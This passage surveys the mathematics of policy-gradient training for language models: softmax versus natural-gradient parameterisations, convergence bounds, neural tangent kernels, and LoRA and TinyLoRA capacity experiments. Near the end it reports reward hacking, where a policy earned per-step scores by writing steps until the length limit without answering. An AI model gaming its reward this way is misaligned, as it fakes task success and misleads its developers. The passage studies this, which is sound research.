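A method called the natural gradient, explained below, gives $\eta\,p(1-p)$. Integrating one over the speed gives the time that each method needs.

| | Speed of $p$ | Time from 0.01 to 0.5 | Time from 0.001 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on $p$ | $\eta$ | $0.49/\eta$ | $0.50/\eta$ |
| Natural gradient | $\eta\,p(1-p)$ | $4.6/\eta$ | $6.9/\eta$ |
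| Gradient ascent on the logit | $\eta\,[p(1-p)]^2$ | $108/\eta$ | $1{,}013/\eta$ |

The learning rate $\eta$ means something different in each row, so these times don't show that logits are 200 times worse than probabilities. If training adjusts $w$, where $z = 2w$, then $p$ moves four times as fast at the same $\eta$, although the available policies are the same. Giving each action its own score, as language models do, doubles the speed. If the learning rates are chosen so that $p$ moves at speed 1 in all three rows when $p = 0.5$, the times from 0.01 to 0.5 are 0.49, 1.15 and 6.8. If the speeds match at $p = 0.01$ instead, the times are 0.49, 0.045 and 0.011, and the order is reversed.

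How much each method slows down when $p$ is small doesn't depend on $\eta$. Gradient ascent on $p$ is as fast at $p = 0.01$ as at $p = 0.5$, but the natural gradient is 25 times slower at 0.01 than at 0.5, and gradient ascent on the logit is 638 times slower. Softmax is therefore part of the reason a rare behaviour responds weakly to its reward.

### The Fisher metric and the natural gradient

To remove the dependence on coordinates, one can measure the size of a step by how much it changes the policy. For a small step $d\theta$, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is approximately

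$$\tfrac12\, F(\theta)\,d\theta^2, \qquad F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

$F$ is the *Fisher information*, and the measure of distance it defines is the *Fisher metric*. In the example, $F$ is $1/[p(1-p)]$ when $p$ is the coordinate. Moving from 1% to 2% therefore counts as a much larger change than moving from 50% to 51%, and the exact KL divergence is about 20 times larger.

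The *natural gradient* divides the ordinary gradient by $F$, which gives the steepest improvement per unit of policy change. In the coordinate $p$, the gradient is 1 and $F$ is $1/(p(1-p))$, so the step is $\eta\,p(1-p)$. In the coordinate $z$, the gradient and $F$ are both $p(1-p)$, so $z$ rises at the constant rate $\eta$. This makes $p$ rise at the rate $\eta\,p(1-p)$, so the policy changes in the same way in both coordinates.

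Natural-gradient updates to $p$ and to $z$ agree exactly only for infinitely small steps. Starting from $p = 0.01$ with $\eta = 1$, one step in $p$ raises $p$ to 0.0199, while one step in $z$ raises it to 0.0267. With $\eta = 0.1$, the results are 0.01099 and 0.01104. Agreement also requires both parameterisations to cover the same policies, because the natural gradient can't reach policies that a parameterisation leaves out.

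Adding $\eta$ to the logit multiplies the odds of the rewarded action by $e^\eta$. This gives the ideal policy under the KL penalty described earlier, with the current policy as the reference and $\beta = 1/\eta$. The natural gradient removes the additional slowdown that softmax causes for rare behaviours, but their probabilities still rise slowly, because doubling a small probability adds little to it.

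With many weights, $F$ becomes a matrix with a row and a column for each weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, so developers have to approximate it. PPO, from which GRPO takes its clipping, draws on the natural gradient but doesn't compute it exactly, so its updates can depend on the choice of coordinates.

### Frank's Price-equation analysis

Steven Frank (2025), an evolutionary biologist, derives a general form for such updates in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. The Price equation is an identity for the change in a population's average trait. If $w_i$ is the relative growth of type $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its trait value, then

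$$\Delta\bar\theta = \text{Cov}(w,\theta) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta\theta]$$

The covariance term gives the change that occurs because some types become more common, and the other term gives the change in the types themselves. Frank rewrites the covariance as the variance of the trait times the slope of growth against the trait. With several traits and added noise, this becomes

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

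The force $f$ is typically the slope of performance, and the metric $M$ rescales it. The bias $b$ covers other systematic changes, such as momentum, and $\xi$ is noise with an average of zero.

The two-action example fits this form if we treat the actions as two types in a population, with trait values of 1 and 0 respectively. The average trait value is $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. If the first type's relative growth is higher by $\eta$, then $p$ changes by $\eta\,p(1-p)$, so natural selection among fixed types follows the same equation as natural-gradient learning.

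In terms of $p$, the three methods have the same force, $\eta$, but their metrics are $1$, $p(1-p)$ and $[p(1-p)]^2$, so choosing a parameterisation amounts to choosing a metric. For a natural gradient with a separate score for each action, the average reward rises at exactly $\eta$ times the reward variance. It therefore can't rise if the reward doesn't vary, just as selection can't change a population whose members don't vary. Frank classifies common training algorithms in similar terms. Plain stochastic gradient descent uses only the force, momentum adds a bias, and Adam also rescales each weight's step.

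The equation has limited predictive value because any update fits it. No experiment could contradict it, and it can't be used to predict which metric a given network will have. Frank calls it, at this stage, "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". Its terms also don't separate the reward's contribution from everything else. For example, momentum counts as bias, but it carries forward the effect of earlier rewards, so the weights keep moving for a while after the rewards stop.

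### How fast softmax policy gradients converge

Softmax also slows training as the policy approaches success. In the two-action example, going from 0.5 to 0.99 takes as long as going from 0.01 to 0.5, and each further tenfold cut in the failure rate takes about ten times as long. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved a general version of this result. For one situation with $K$ actions, rewards between 0 and 1, exact gradients and a suitable step size, the gap between the average reward and the best possible reward after $t$ steps is at most

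$$\frac{1}{c^2\,t}$$

where $c$ is a lower limit on the best action's probability throughout training. If all actions start out equally likely, the gap is at most $5K^2/t$. A matching lower bound shows that the $1/t$ rate can't be improved except by a constant factor.

The constant $c$ can be very small. In one of their examples, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts by choosing the worst action 94% of the time. If the best action starts with a probability of 5% and the second-best with 1%, the policy soon learns to choose the best one. If those two probabilities are swapped, the second-best action's score at first rises more than four times as fast as the best action's, and the policy shifts toward the second-best action before it learns to choose the best one.

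The same effect lowered the probability of the best answer from 10% to 9.7% in the previous section's example with a best, a good and a bad answer. A natural-gradient step of the same nominal size raises it to 11.6%. With a separate score for every answer, the natural gradient changes each answer's probability in proportion to that probability times the answer's advantage, so the best answer never becomes less likely. The rewards and the starting policy are the same in both cases, so the loss of coverage in this example comes from the parameterisation.

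Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, compared the three methods on tasks with many states, where each action leads to another state. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, so that the task has an effective length of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. They proved that the natural gradient comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible total in at most

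$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon}$$

updates, however many states and actions there are. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 2,000 updates. Liu, Li and Wei (2024) sharpened the comparison in *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods*. At any constant step size, direct adjustment of the probabilities and the natural gradient both shrink the gap exponentially, while plain softmax doesn't.

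Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) proved how bad plain softmax can get in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*. They constructed tasks with at most three actions per state on which training needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to bring the average gap down to 0.07. Here $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The gradients are exact, every action starts out equally likely, and episodes start in every state with equal probability, so neither noise nor poor exploration causes the delay.

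The cause is a chain of states in which the right action leads to high reward only once the policy has learned what to do further along the chain. Until then, training makes that action less likely, so its gradient is tiny by the time it does. The learning time for each main state is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places before it in the order of learning. Ignoring constants, 1,000 updates for one state become about 32,000 for the state two places later and 5.6 million two places after that.

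The theorem shows that a correct reward, exact gradients and an even start are not enough to guarantee reasonably fast learning. This is a worst case, and it doesn't show that language-model training is anywhere near as slow. The theorem applies to policies with a separate score for every action in every state, while a language model shares its weights across all inputs and usually starts with useful knowledge.

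### Alternatives to softmax

Mei and colleagues proved that the gap shrinks exponentially with an entropy bonus, though training then converges to the best policy for the changed objective, and that policy keeps some randomness. But Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* that the known guarantees can still involve exponentially large constants for tasks with many states, so they replaced softmax itself.

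Softmax maps scores to the policy that maximises the average score minus the KL divergence from a reference policy. Labbi and colleagues replace KL with another divergence, which they also use as a penalty during training. For a family called Tsallis divergences, they proved that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The guarantee covers noisy gradients and does not require computing the Fisher matrix, but it applies only to policies with a separate score for every action in every state.

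In the two-action example, with an even reference policy and a Tsallis parameter of 0.1, training must lower an action's score by 37 relative to the other's to reduce its probability to 1%, compared with 4.6 under softmax. The policy is therefore much less likely to stop choosing an action too early, which is where the improvement comes from.

But an action that has already fallen to 1% recovers more slowly under the Tsallis map than under softmax. Without the penalty, the paper's gradient formula gives both maps the same speed at $p = 0.5$, but at $p = 0.01$ the Tsallis map is over 1,000 times slower. If the reference policy gives the action a probability of 1%, the first step is the same size under both maps. The new parameterisation mainly protects behaviours the model already has, and is less help with behaviours the base model rarely produces.

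### From one input to many

So far, each situation has had its own adjustable numbers. A language model uses the same weights for every input, so rewarding one answer also changes its answers to other questions. Let $z(x)$ be the score of an action on input $x$. After a small step on $x$, the score on another input $x'$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta z(x') \approx \eta\,K(x',x)\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial z(x)}, \qquad K(x',x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\cdot\nabla_\theta z(x)$$

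$K$ is the *empirical neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much the two gradients overlap. If both scores depend on the same weights in the same way, the overlap is large and the scores rise together. The overlap is zero if they depend on separate weights, and negative if they depend on shared weights in opposite ways. The kernel is called "empirical" because it uses the network's current weights, unlike the theoretical kernel for infinitely wide networks.

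Suppose the gradients have length 1 and an overlap of 0.6. A reward on $x$ then moves the score on $x'$ 60% as much as the score on $x$. But if the rewarded action has a probability of 1% on $x$ and 50% on $x'$, its probability rises about 15 times as much on $x'$ as on $x$, because $p(1-p)$ is much larger there. Someone who measured probabilities would conclude that the reward had mostly affected $x'$, even though it was only applied to $x$.

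Ren and Sutherland (2024) use this kernel to study language models in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They write the change in the log-probabilities on $x'$ as a product of three factors: the gap between the model's prediction and its target on $x$, the kernel, and a term that converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. For longer texts, they sum the tokens' contributions.

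In one set of experiments, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models on questions with preferred replies and tracked how likely other replies became. Learning a reply also made paraphrases of it more likely. More surprisingly, replies to other training questions kept becoming more likely as answers to the same question. They suggest this may explain why fine-tuning can strengthen some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases from another. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't rule out other causes.

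Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is meant to make preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely, but too much of it can make even the preferred replies less likely. Ren and Sutherland also used the framework to explain this problem, which they attribute to a *squeezing effect*. Lowering the log-probability of one output raises the score of every other output in proportion to its own probability, so the most likely of the others gains the most. The table shows one step of size 1 that lowers the log-probability of output D.

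| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 15% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| After | 88.7% | 8.7% | 2.6% | 0.02% |

Penalising D, which appears only once in 1,000 outputs, has nearly halved the probabilities of B and C. If B is the preferred reply and the step that raises it is too weak, B ends up less likely than before. A natural-gradient step would lower only D's score and leave the other three in the same proportions, so the size of this side effect also depends on the parameterisation. A policy gradient has much less of this problem because it rarely samples D, while DPO can take D from a fixed dataset and penalise it at every pass.

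### What later work found about the kernel

The kernel is most useful when it changes little during training, because the base model's gradients then predict which other behaviours a reward will affect. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) tested this on 14 language tasks and found that a fixed kernel often describes fine-tuning when developers phrase the task as a natural prompt. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many analyses assume the kernel stays fixed, and shows that penalising movement away from the pre-trained model can keep training close to the fixed-kernel approximation.

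It may be enough to meet a weaker condition, that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable during training. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that Ren and Sutherland confirmed this for language-model fine-tuning. It also proves that one-step influence is symmetric, so a small step towards output A raises the log-probability of output B by as much as an equal step towards B raises that of A. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), extends the framework to GRPO and uses it to identify tokens in wrong answers that training should not penalise. The thesis tested language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to over-refusal, where models refuse harmless requests,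 but tracks only the first token of each reply to keep the calculation manageable.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives a version for reinforcement learning. The change on one input is a sum over all sampled outputs, each weighted by its reward and its kernel overlap. Part of the overlap comes from the features the network passes to its output layer. Tomihari measured how similar these features are for different inputs, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average was 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B, and every value was above zero.

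When the features all overlap positively, this part of the update raises a rewarded token more than any other token in every context, including contexts where it doesn't fit. Tomihari offers this to explain why reinforcement learning makes models more confident and less varied. The argument assumes a positive reward, but GRPO also gives negative advantages, which lower tokens across contexts in the same way, so similar features alone can't explain the whole loss of variety.

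The rest of the overlap depends on the output layer, and Tomihari found that this layer approaches its final weights sooner than the others. Training it alone before training the whole model made reinforcement learning faster with the same reward, so the gain came from training the output layer first.

### Which measures survive a change of coordinates

Some measures of transfer depend only on the policies, so reparameterising the policies leaves these measures unchanged. They include the pass rate, the reward variance, the KL divergence from the base model, and the difference in behaviour between two models trained with different rewards. Mutual information between the reward rule and the weights also stays the same if the old and new weights correspond one-to-one.

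The length of a gradient, the distance between two sets of weights and the learning rate all depend on the coordinates. In the example with $z = 2w$, the same change of policy moves $w$ half as far as $z$. This matters when developers compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, because LoRA's scaling constant affects how far a given learning rate moves the policy.

The kernel also depends on the coordinates. Suppose two scores have gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. A step on the second input moves the first score by 60% as much as the second. If training instead adjusts a parameter equal to half the first weight, as with $w$ above, the figure becomes 115%, even though the model can represent exactly the same policies. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore generalise differently from the same reward. This is one reason a shared initialisation matters in the later experiments on traits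 transmitted through unrelated data.

Even a measure that doesn't depend on coordinates can give a different result when training uses different coordinates, because the run may end at a different policy. Starting from $p = 0.01$, training for a time of $10/\eta$ raises the probability of the rewarded action to 99.6% with the natural gradient, but only to 1.1% with gradient ascent on the logit. The counterfactual effect of the reward, compared with no reward, is about 99 percentage points in the first case and 0.1 in the second. An experiment can therefore measure a reward's effect only for a particular parameterisation, optimiser and length of training.

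## Experiments that limit the trainable parameters or enrich the feedback

If rewards carry few bits of information, a model should be able to store what it learns from them in very few trainable parameters. Several researchers have tested this by reducing the number of trainable parameters to see when training stops working. Others have given the model much more feedback per episode to see whether it learns faster or needs more trainable parameters.

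### LoRA from rank 1 to rank 512

In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 and compared the results with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. The best learning rate differs between these settings, so they searched for it separately in each.

The supervised training consisted of one pass over Tulu 3, a collection of instructions with replies, and over part of OpenThoughts3, a collection of worked reasoning. Performance was measured by how well the models predicted the text. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning improved along nearly the same curve. Lower-rank LoRA followed this curve at first but then improved more slowly, and the slowdown began sooner at smaller ranks.

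A rough calculation suggests why. Earlier work found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and the text in such datasets has about 1 bit of uncertainty per token. A rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, so it could memorise about 6 million tokens. Thinking Machines note that the calculation overestimates the capacity a model needs, because learning something useful from a text doesn't require memorising it.

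In reinforcement learning, by contrast, rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs. They trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on the harder MATH set, with a reward for a correct final answer. (They avoided Qwen here because its pre-training data included material that improves its maths.) In a larger test with Qwen3-8B-Base on a harder set of problems, the learning curves were almost identical at every rank, and both LoRA and full fine-tuning produced longer answers with more backtracking and self-checking. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a small independent reproduction on Qwen3-4B, also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning when there was little data.

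The bound of one bit per episode predicts this. The MATH run could supply at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter could store about 6 million. By the same bound, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training episodes supplied at most 5.3 million bits, and Thinking Machines predict that a low-rank LoRA could reproduce its results. They also say the bound may apply only to policy gradients, since an algorithm that learns to predict its environment could extract more from each episode.

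But even the smallest ordinary LoRA can store far more information than the bound requires, so the experiment can't distinguish a run that stored 300,000 bits from one that stored 300.

### Placement, batch size and learning rate

How well LoRA learns depends on which matrices it is applied to, as well as on the number of trainable parameters. A transformer layer contains attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and MLP matrices, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. Thinking Machines found that LoRA on the attention matrices alone did worse than LoRA on the MLP matrices alone, even when both had about 250 million trainable parameters. This was true for reinforcement learning as well as supervised training. They suggest that the layers with the most parameters contribute most to the neural tangent kernel, so LoRA behaves like full fine-tuning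 only if it covers those layers.

Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. In training on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, the gap grew with batch size and didn't depend on rank, so limited capacity can't explain it. The likely cause is that training adjusts the two factors of the product $BA$ instead of the matrix itself. Both methods did best with small batches, so the gap may matter little in practice.

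The product form also makes some settings redundant. Thinking Machines set LoRA's scaling constant to $\alpha/r$, where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a number that the developer chooses. $B$ starts at zero and $A$ starts at random values of typical size $\text{init}_A$. The optimiser Adam moves each number by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. For any positive $p$ and $q$, training therefore produces the same sequence of policies after the change

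$$\alpha \to \frac{\alpha}{pq},\quad \text{init}_A \to p\,\text{init}_A,\quad LR_A \to p\,LR_A,\quad LR_B \to q\,LR_B$$

This makes $A$ larger by a factor of $p$ and $B$ larger by a factor of $q$ throughout training, and the smaller $\alpha$ cancels both. The result is exact if Adam's small stabilising constant is zero. Only two combinations of the four settings affect learning. The product $\alpha\cdot\text{init}_A\cdot LR_B$ sets the size of the first updates, and $\text{init}_A/LR_A$ sets how many steps it takes to change $A$ substantially.

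Dividing by $r$ has a similar effect. $BA$ is a sum of $r$ rank-1 matrices with the same expected first update, so the division turns the sum into an average whose expected value doesn't depend on the rank. The early learning curves were so close across ranks that the researchers suspected a bug. The best learning rate for LoRA was also about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning in both kinds of training, and the researchers have no adequate explanation for that ratio. Comparing LoRA and full fine-tuning at a single learning rate can therefore make a badly chosen rate look like a lack of capacity.

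### Thirteen parameters

To find out how much smaller an update could be, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed TinyLoRA. It starts from the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix, which writes the matrix as a set of input directions, a matching set of output directions and a strength for each pair. TinyLoRA keeps the $r$ strongest pairs, in matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$, and changes how they combine:

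$$\Delta W = U\,\Sigma\,M\,V^\top, \qquad M = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change that TinyLoRA adds to the weight matrix. The $P_i$ are random $r \times r$ matrices that stay fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. Several weight matrices can share the same $v_i$, so the whole update can shrink to a single number. The researchers used $r = 2$ in the main experiments because larger values made performance worse. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has 196 matrices to adapt, so 13 numbers is about one per 15 matrices.

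Training only 13 parameters, stored in 26 bytes, brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% accuracy on GSM8K. Training 120 parameters brought it to 95%. Both runs used GRPO with a reward for exactly matching the right answer.

The size of this improvement depends on the starting score, and the paper gives two. In the text, the untrained model scores 76%, which would make the gain 15 points. In a table, the same model scores 88.2% before training, which would make the gain about 3 points, and the 3-billion-parameter version scores 76.0%. The table's baselines come from another research group's experiments, so different prompts or scoring might explain the discrepancy. Liu and colleagues found that prompt wording had large effects on Qwen's maths scores. The 91% is therefore better evidence of the final accuracy than of how much the 26 bytes added.

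Supervised training with the same number of parameters did worse than reinforcement learning, reaching 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They suggest that a target text doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model uses capacity to learn wording and other details. With rewards, irrelevant features vary from sample to sample and their effects cancel, while useful features consistently lead to reward.

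This explanation is plausible, but the two methods also trained on different text. The supervised texts came from outside the model, while GRPO used the model's own outputs. A fairer test of the reward would be to fine-tune an equally small adapter on the model's own correct answers, which contain no more information about the reward than GRPO's rewards do. The researchers acknowledge that supervised training might behave differently on such outputs.

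For harder tests, they trained on 8,523 difficult MATH problems and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks, from GSM8K to the AIME competition.

| Model | Numbers trained | Before | After | Full fine-tuning | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16 | 32.7 | 37.1 | 48.0 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 252 | 32.7 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66% |
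| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 40.3 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 196 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 59.5 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 392 | 37.2 | 52.8 | 59.5 | 70% |

The "before" and "full fine-tuning" scores again come from the other group, so the shares are approximate. The starting average for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also includes the disputed GSM8K score, but most of that model's gain comes from the other five benchmarks. The starting model clearly affects how small an update can be. The larger instruction-tuned model needed fewer trainable parameters than the smaller one, but the specialised maths model needed more than the instruction-tuned model of the same size.

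Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. With fewer than five trained parameters, Llama hardly improved on GSM8K, while Qwen3-8B gained about 5 points with only one. With 100, the 3-billion-parameter Llama reached 60% and the Qwen model of that size averaged 74%. Morris and colleagues say Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems, though architecture might also explain the difference. All their tests were in maths.

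### What the 26 bytes measure

Thirteen 16-bit numbers can take at most $2^{208}$ combinations of values. For an onlooker who knows the base model, the random matrices and the training program, the trained weights can therefore hold at most 208 bits about the reward rule. The GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes, or 90,000 episodes, whose rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits. At most about 0.2% of that could have ended up in the weights. This is a much tighter limit than the count of episodes gives. (The researchers also picked the best of seven learning rates for each size of update, but this choice adds less than 3 bits.)

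The base model's billions of weights already hold the information needed to do arithmetic and understand a word problem. The 208-bit update only has to change how the model uses that information, so its size doesn't measure how much information those skills require. The instruction "Show your working in full." is also 208 bits (26 bytes) long in plain text, and an instruction like that can raise a model's maths score without teaching it any maths. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may already have the knowledge and need only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. If Qwen had already seen the problems or similar ones, the update would have even less to supply.

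A capacity experiment like this one shows that a small update is sufficient. It can't show that ordinary training makes a small update, because full fine-tuning may change many weights unnecessarily. It also can't show how much of the new behaviour the reward determined. If any reward that favoured complete answers would have pushed the 13 numbers to similar values, then rewarding correctness in particular made little difference, even though the update still takes 26 bytes. Measuring that difference would require training the same 13 numbers with another reward and comparing the two models. Morris and colleagues varied the size of the update and the training method, but kept the exact-match reward in all their reinforcement-learning runs.

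### Which weights change without a limit

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning in which every weight was free to change. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

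The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices, and the changes had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. This is consistent with the success of rank-1 LoRA because rank counts independent directions regardless of their size. A matrix of small scattered changes can therefore have full rank even if one direction produces nearly all the useful effect.

The researchers then repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The resulting models scored at least as high on tests as the original ones, and all their weights matched those from the first runs to within 0.0001. But the researchers needed a finished run to learn which weights to train. Listing an arbitrary fifth of 7 billion weights takes about 5 billion bits, so a sparse update can still need a very long description.

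The base model partly determines which weights change in training, so those weights are partly predictable without knowing the reward. When Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. The overlap also exceeded chance when they changed the seed, the data and the algorithm together.

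The sparsity depended mostly on how close the training texts were to what the model already produced, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' work on forgetting. The reward isn't the main reason, since supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct outputs left 91% of the weights unchanged. Direct preference optimisation on texts unlike the model's own outputs left only about 7% unchanged. A KL penalty made almost no difference.

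Rounding hides some of the weight changes. These models store weights in a 16-bit format with about two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, the values this format can represent are about 0.00012 apart, so a much smaller change to a weight is lost. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) attributes part of the apparent sparsity to this effect. It also finds that reinforcement learning mostly avoids a matrix's principal (strongest) directions, while supervised fine-tuning targets them.

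TinyLoRA trains only within the strongest directions and still recovers most of the gain. Full training may tend to use other directions, but they evidently aren't necessary for these maths tasks. Where the weights changed is therefore a poor guide to what the model learned from the reward.

### LoRA rank and KL divergence

A small adapter may also limit how far the policy moves. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, derived a bound for a single-layer classifier with $k$ inputs and small updates:

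$$D(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_0) \le \mu e^{\mu}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{rk}\,\big(\|B_0\|\,\|\Delta A\| + \|A_0\|\,\|\Delta B\|\big)$$

Here $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the adapter's starting matrices, and $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ are their changes during training. The factor $\sqrt r$ lets the upper bound grow with the rank. The full theorem assumes that $B_0$ is random and non-zero, although LoRA normally starts with $B$ at zero. Rottman and colleagues present the bound as qualitative intuition, and a bound that grows with rank doesn't prove that the actual divergence grows too.

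The test used Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K for 300 steps. The KL divergence did grow with rank, and was about ten times larger at ranks of 64 and above than at ranks of 16 and below. Accuracy changed much less. For Qwen without a KL penalty, it was 76.0% at rank 4 and 77.6% at rank 128. This is another reason not to treat KL divergence as a measure of how much a model learned.

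On Gemma, full fine-tuning without a KL penalty ended with a reward of zero, while rank-16 LoRA kept a high reward with or without the penalty. This suggests that a low rank can stabilise training. But the researchers used the same learning rate across their experiments, and the best rate for full fine-tuning is usually about ten times lower than for LoRA, so full fine-tuning might have been stable at a lower rate. They also used only one random seed per setting, and they call the evidence preliminary.

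### Adding feedback within an episode

If capacity limits learning, richer feedback should require a larger adapter. Gernitis tested this in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 student project for a Stanford course. He trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with three kinds of feedback: one reward for a correct final answer, a score for each reasoning step, and a larger model's score for each token. The table shows accuracy on held-out problems, averaged over three seeds. The base model scored 37.5%.

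| Feedback | Rank 1 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 55.0% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Each step, best checkpoint | 46.7% | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| Each token, from a teacher | 42.7% | 43.0% | 42.0% |

Rank 1 was enough in every case, within the noise. Gernitis concludes that this falsifies the capacity hypothesis, but the test is too small to show that. Each run had only 1,600 episodes, so the final-answer rewards carried at most 1,600 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has around a million parameters and might store 2 million bits, so even the token-level runs, which covered at most 2.5 million tokens, may not have filled it. The evaluation used only 100 problems, which gives an uncertainty of about 5 points.

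Accuracy fell to roughly zero in all the step-level runs. The scoring model rated how plausible each step looked, without access to the right answer, and the training program added up the scores of later steps. The policy learned to keep writing steps until it reached the length limit, without giving an answer. This is *reward hacking*, where a model earns reward in a way the designer didn't intend. The extra scores gave the policy more information about the reward rule, but the rule was a poor measure of whether the policy had solved the problem.

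*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a small, undated personal study, more cleanly isolates the amount of information in the training signal. Its author trained tiny networks to memorise one random number between 1 and $N$. Supervised training took two episodes at every $N$. With a right-or-wrong reward, training took 19 episodes for $N = 10$, 129 for $N = 100$ and 599 for $N = 500$, close to what random guessing would need. A reward for getting closer to the target, which should have helped, took 7,004 episodes at $N = 10$ and did not succeed within 10,000 at larger $N$. The author attributes this to reward hacking, though poor optimisation could also be the cause. In a companion experiment with language models and LoRA, only 3 of 120 runs converged, so it gives no evidence about the effect of LoRA rank.

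### On-policy distillation

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Usually the student learns from texts that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, gives each token $y_t$ the advantage

$$A_t = \log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

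where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the advantage is $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.3$. On average, these updates reduce the KL divergence of the student from the teacher at each token. The teacher doesn't have to write anything, because a single pass over the student's text gives all the probabilities.

The scores can show where an answer went wrong. In one example, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and didn't account for melting. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the mistaken approach, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the reasoning before it.

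To compare this feedback with ordinary rewards, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths with reinforcement learning, using a rank-128 LoRA, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's performance in under 10 steps, while the original run had needed 70. Because it also used shorter outputs and smaller batches, the second run needed an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute.

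That figure doesn't include training the teacher. The teacher had to find a good strategy through reinforcement learning, whereas the student only had to copy it. By the data-processing inequality, the student can't learn more about the original reward rule than the teacher's weights contain. The token scores carry many more bits than the original rewards, but those bits describe the teacher's policy. The speed-up in steps was also far smaller than the ratio of scored tokens to rewards, which was thousands to one, so the number of available bits doesn't predict training time.

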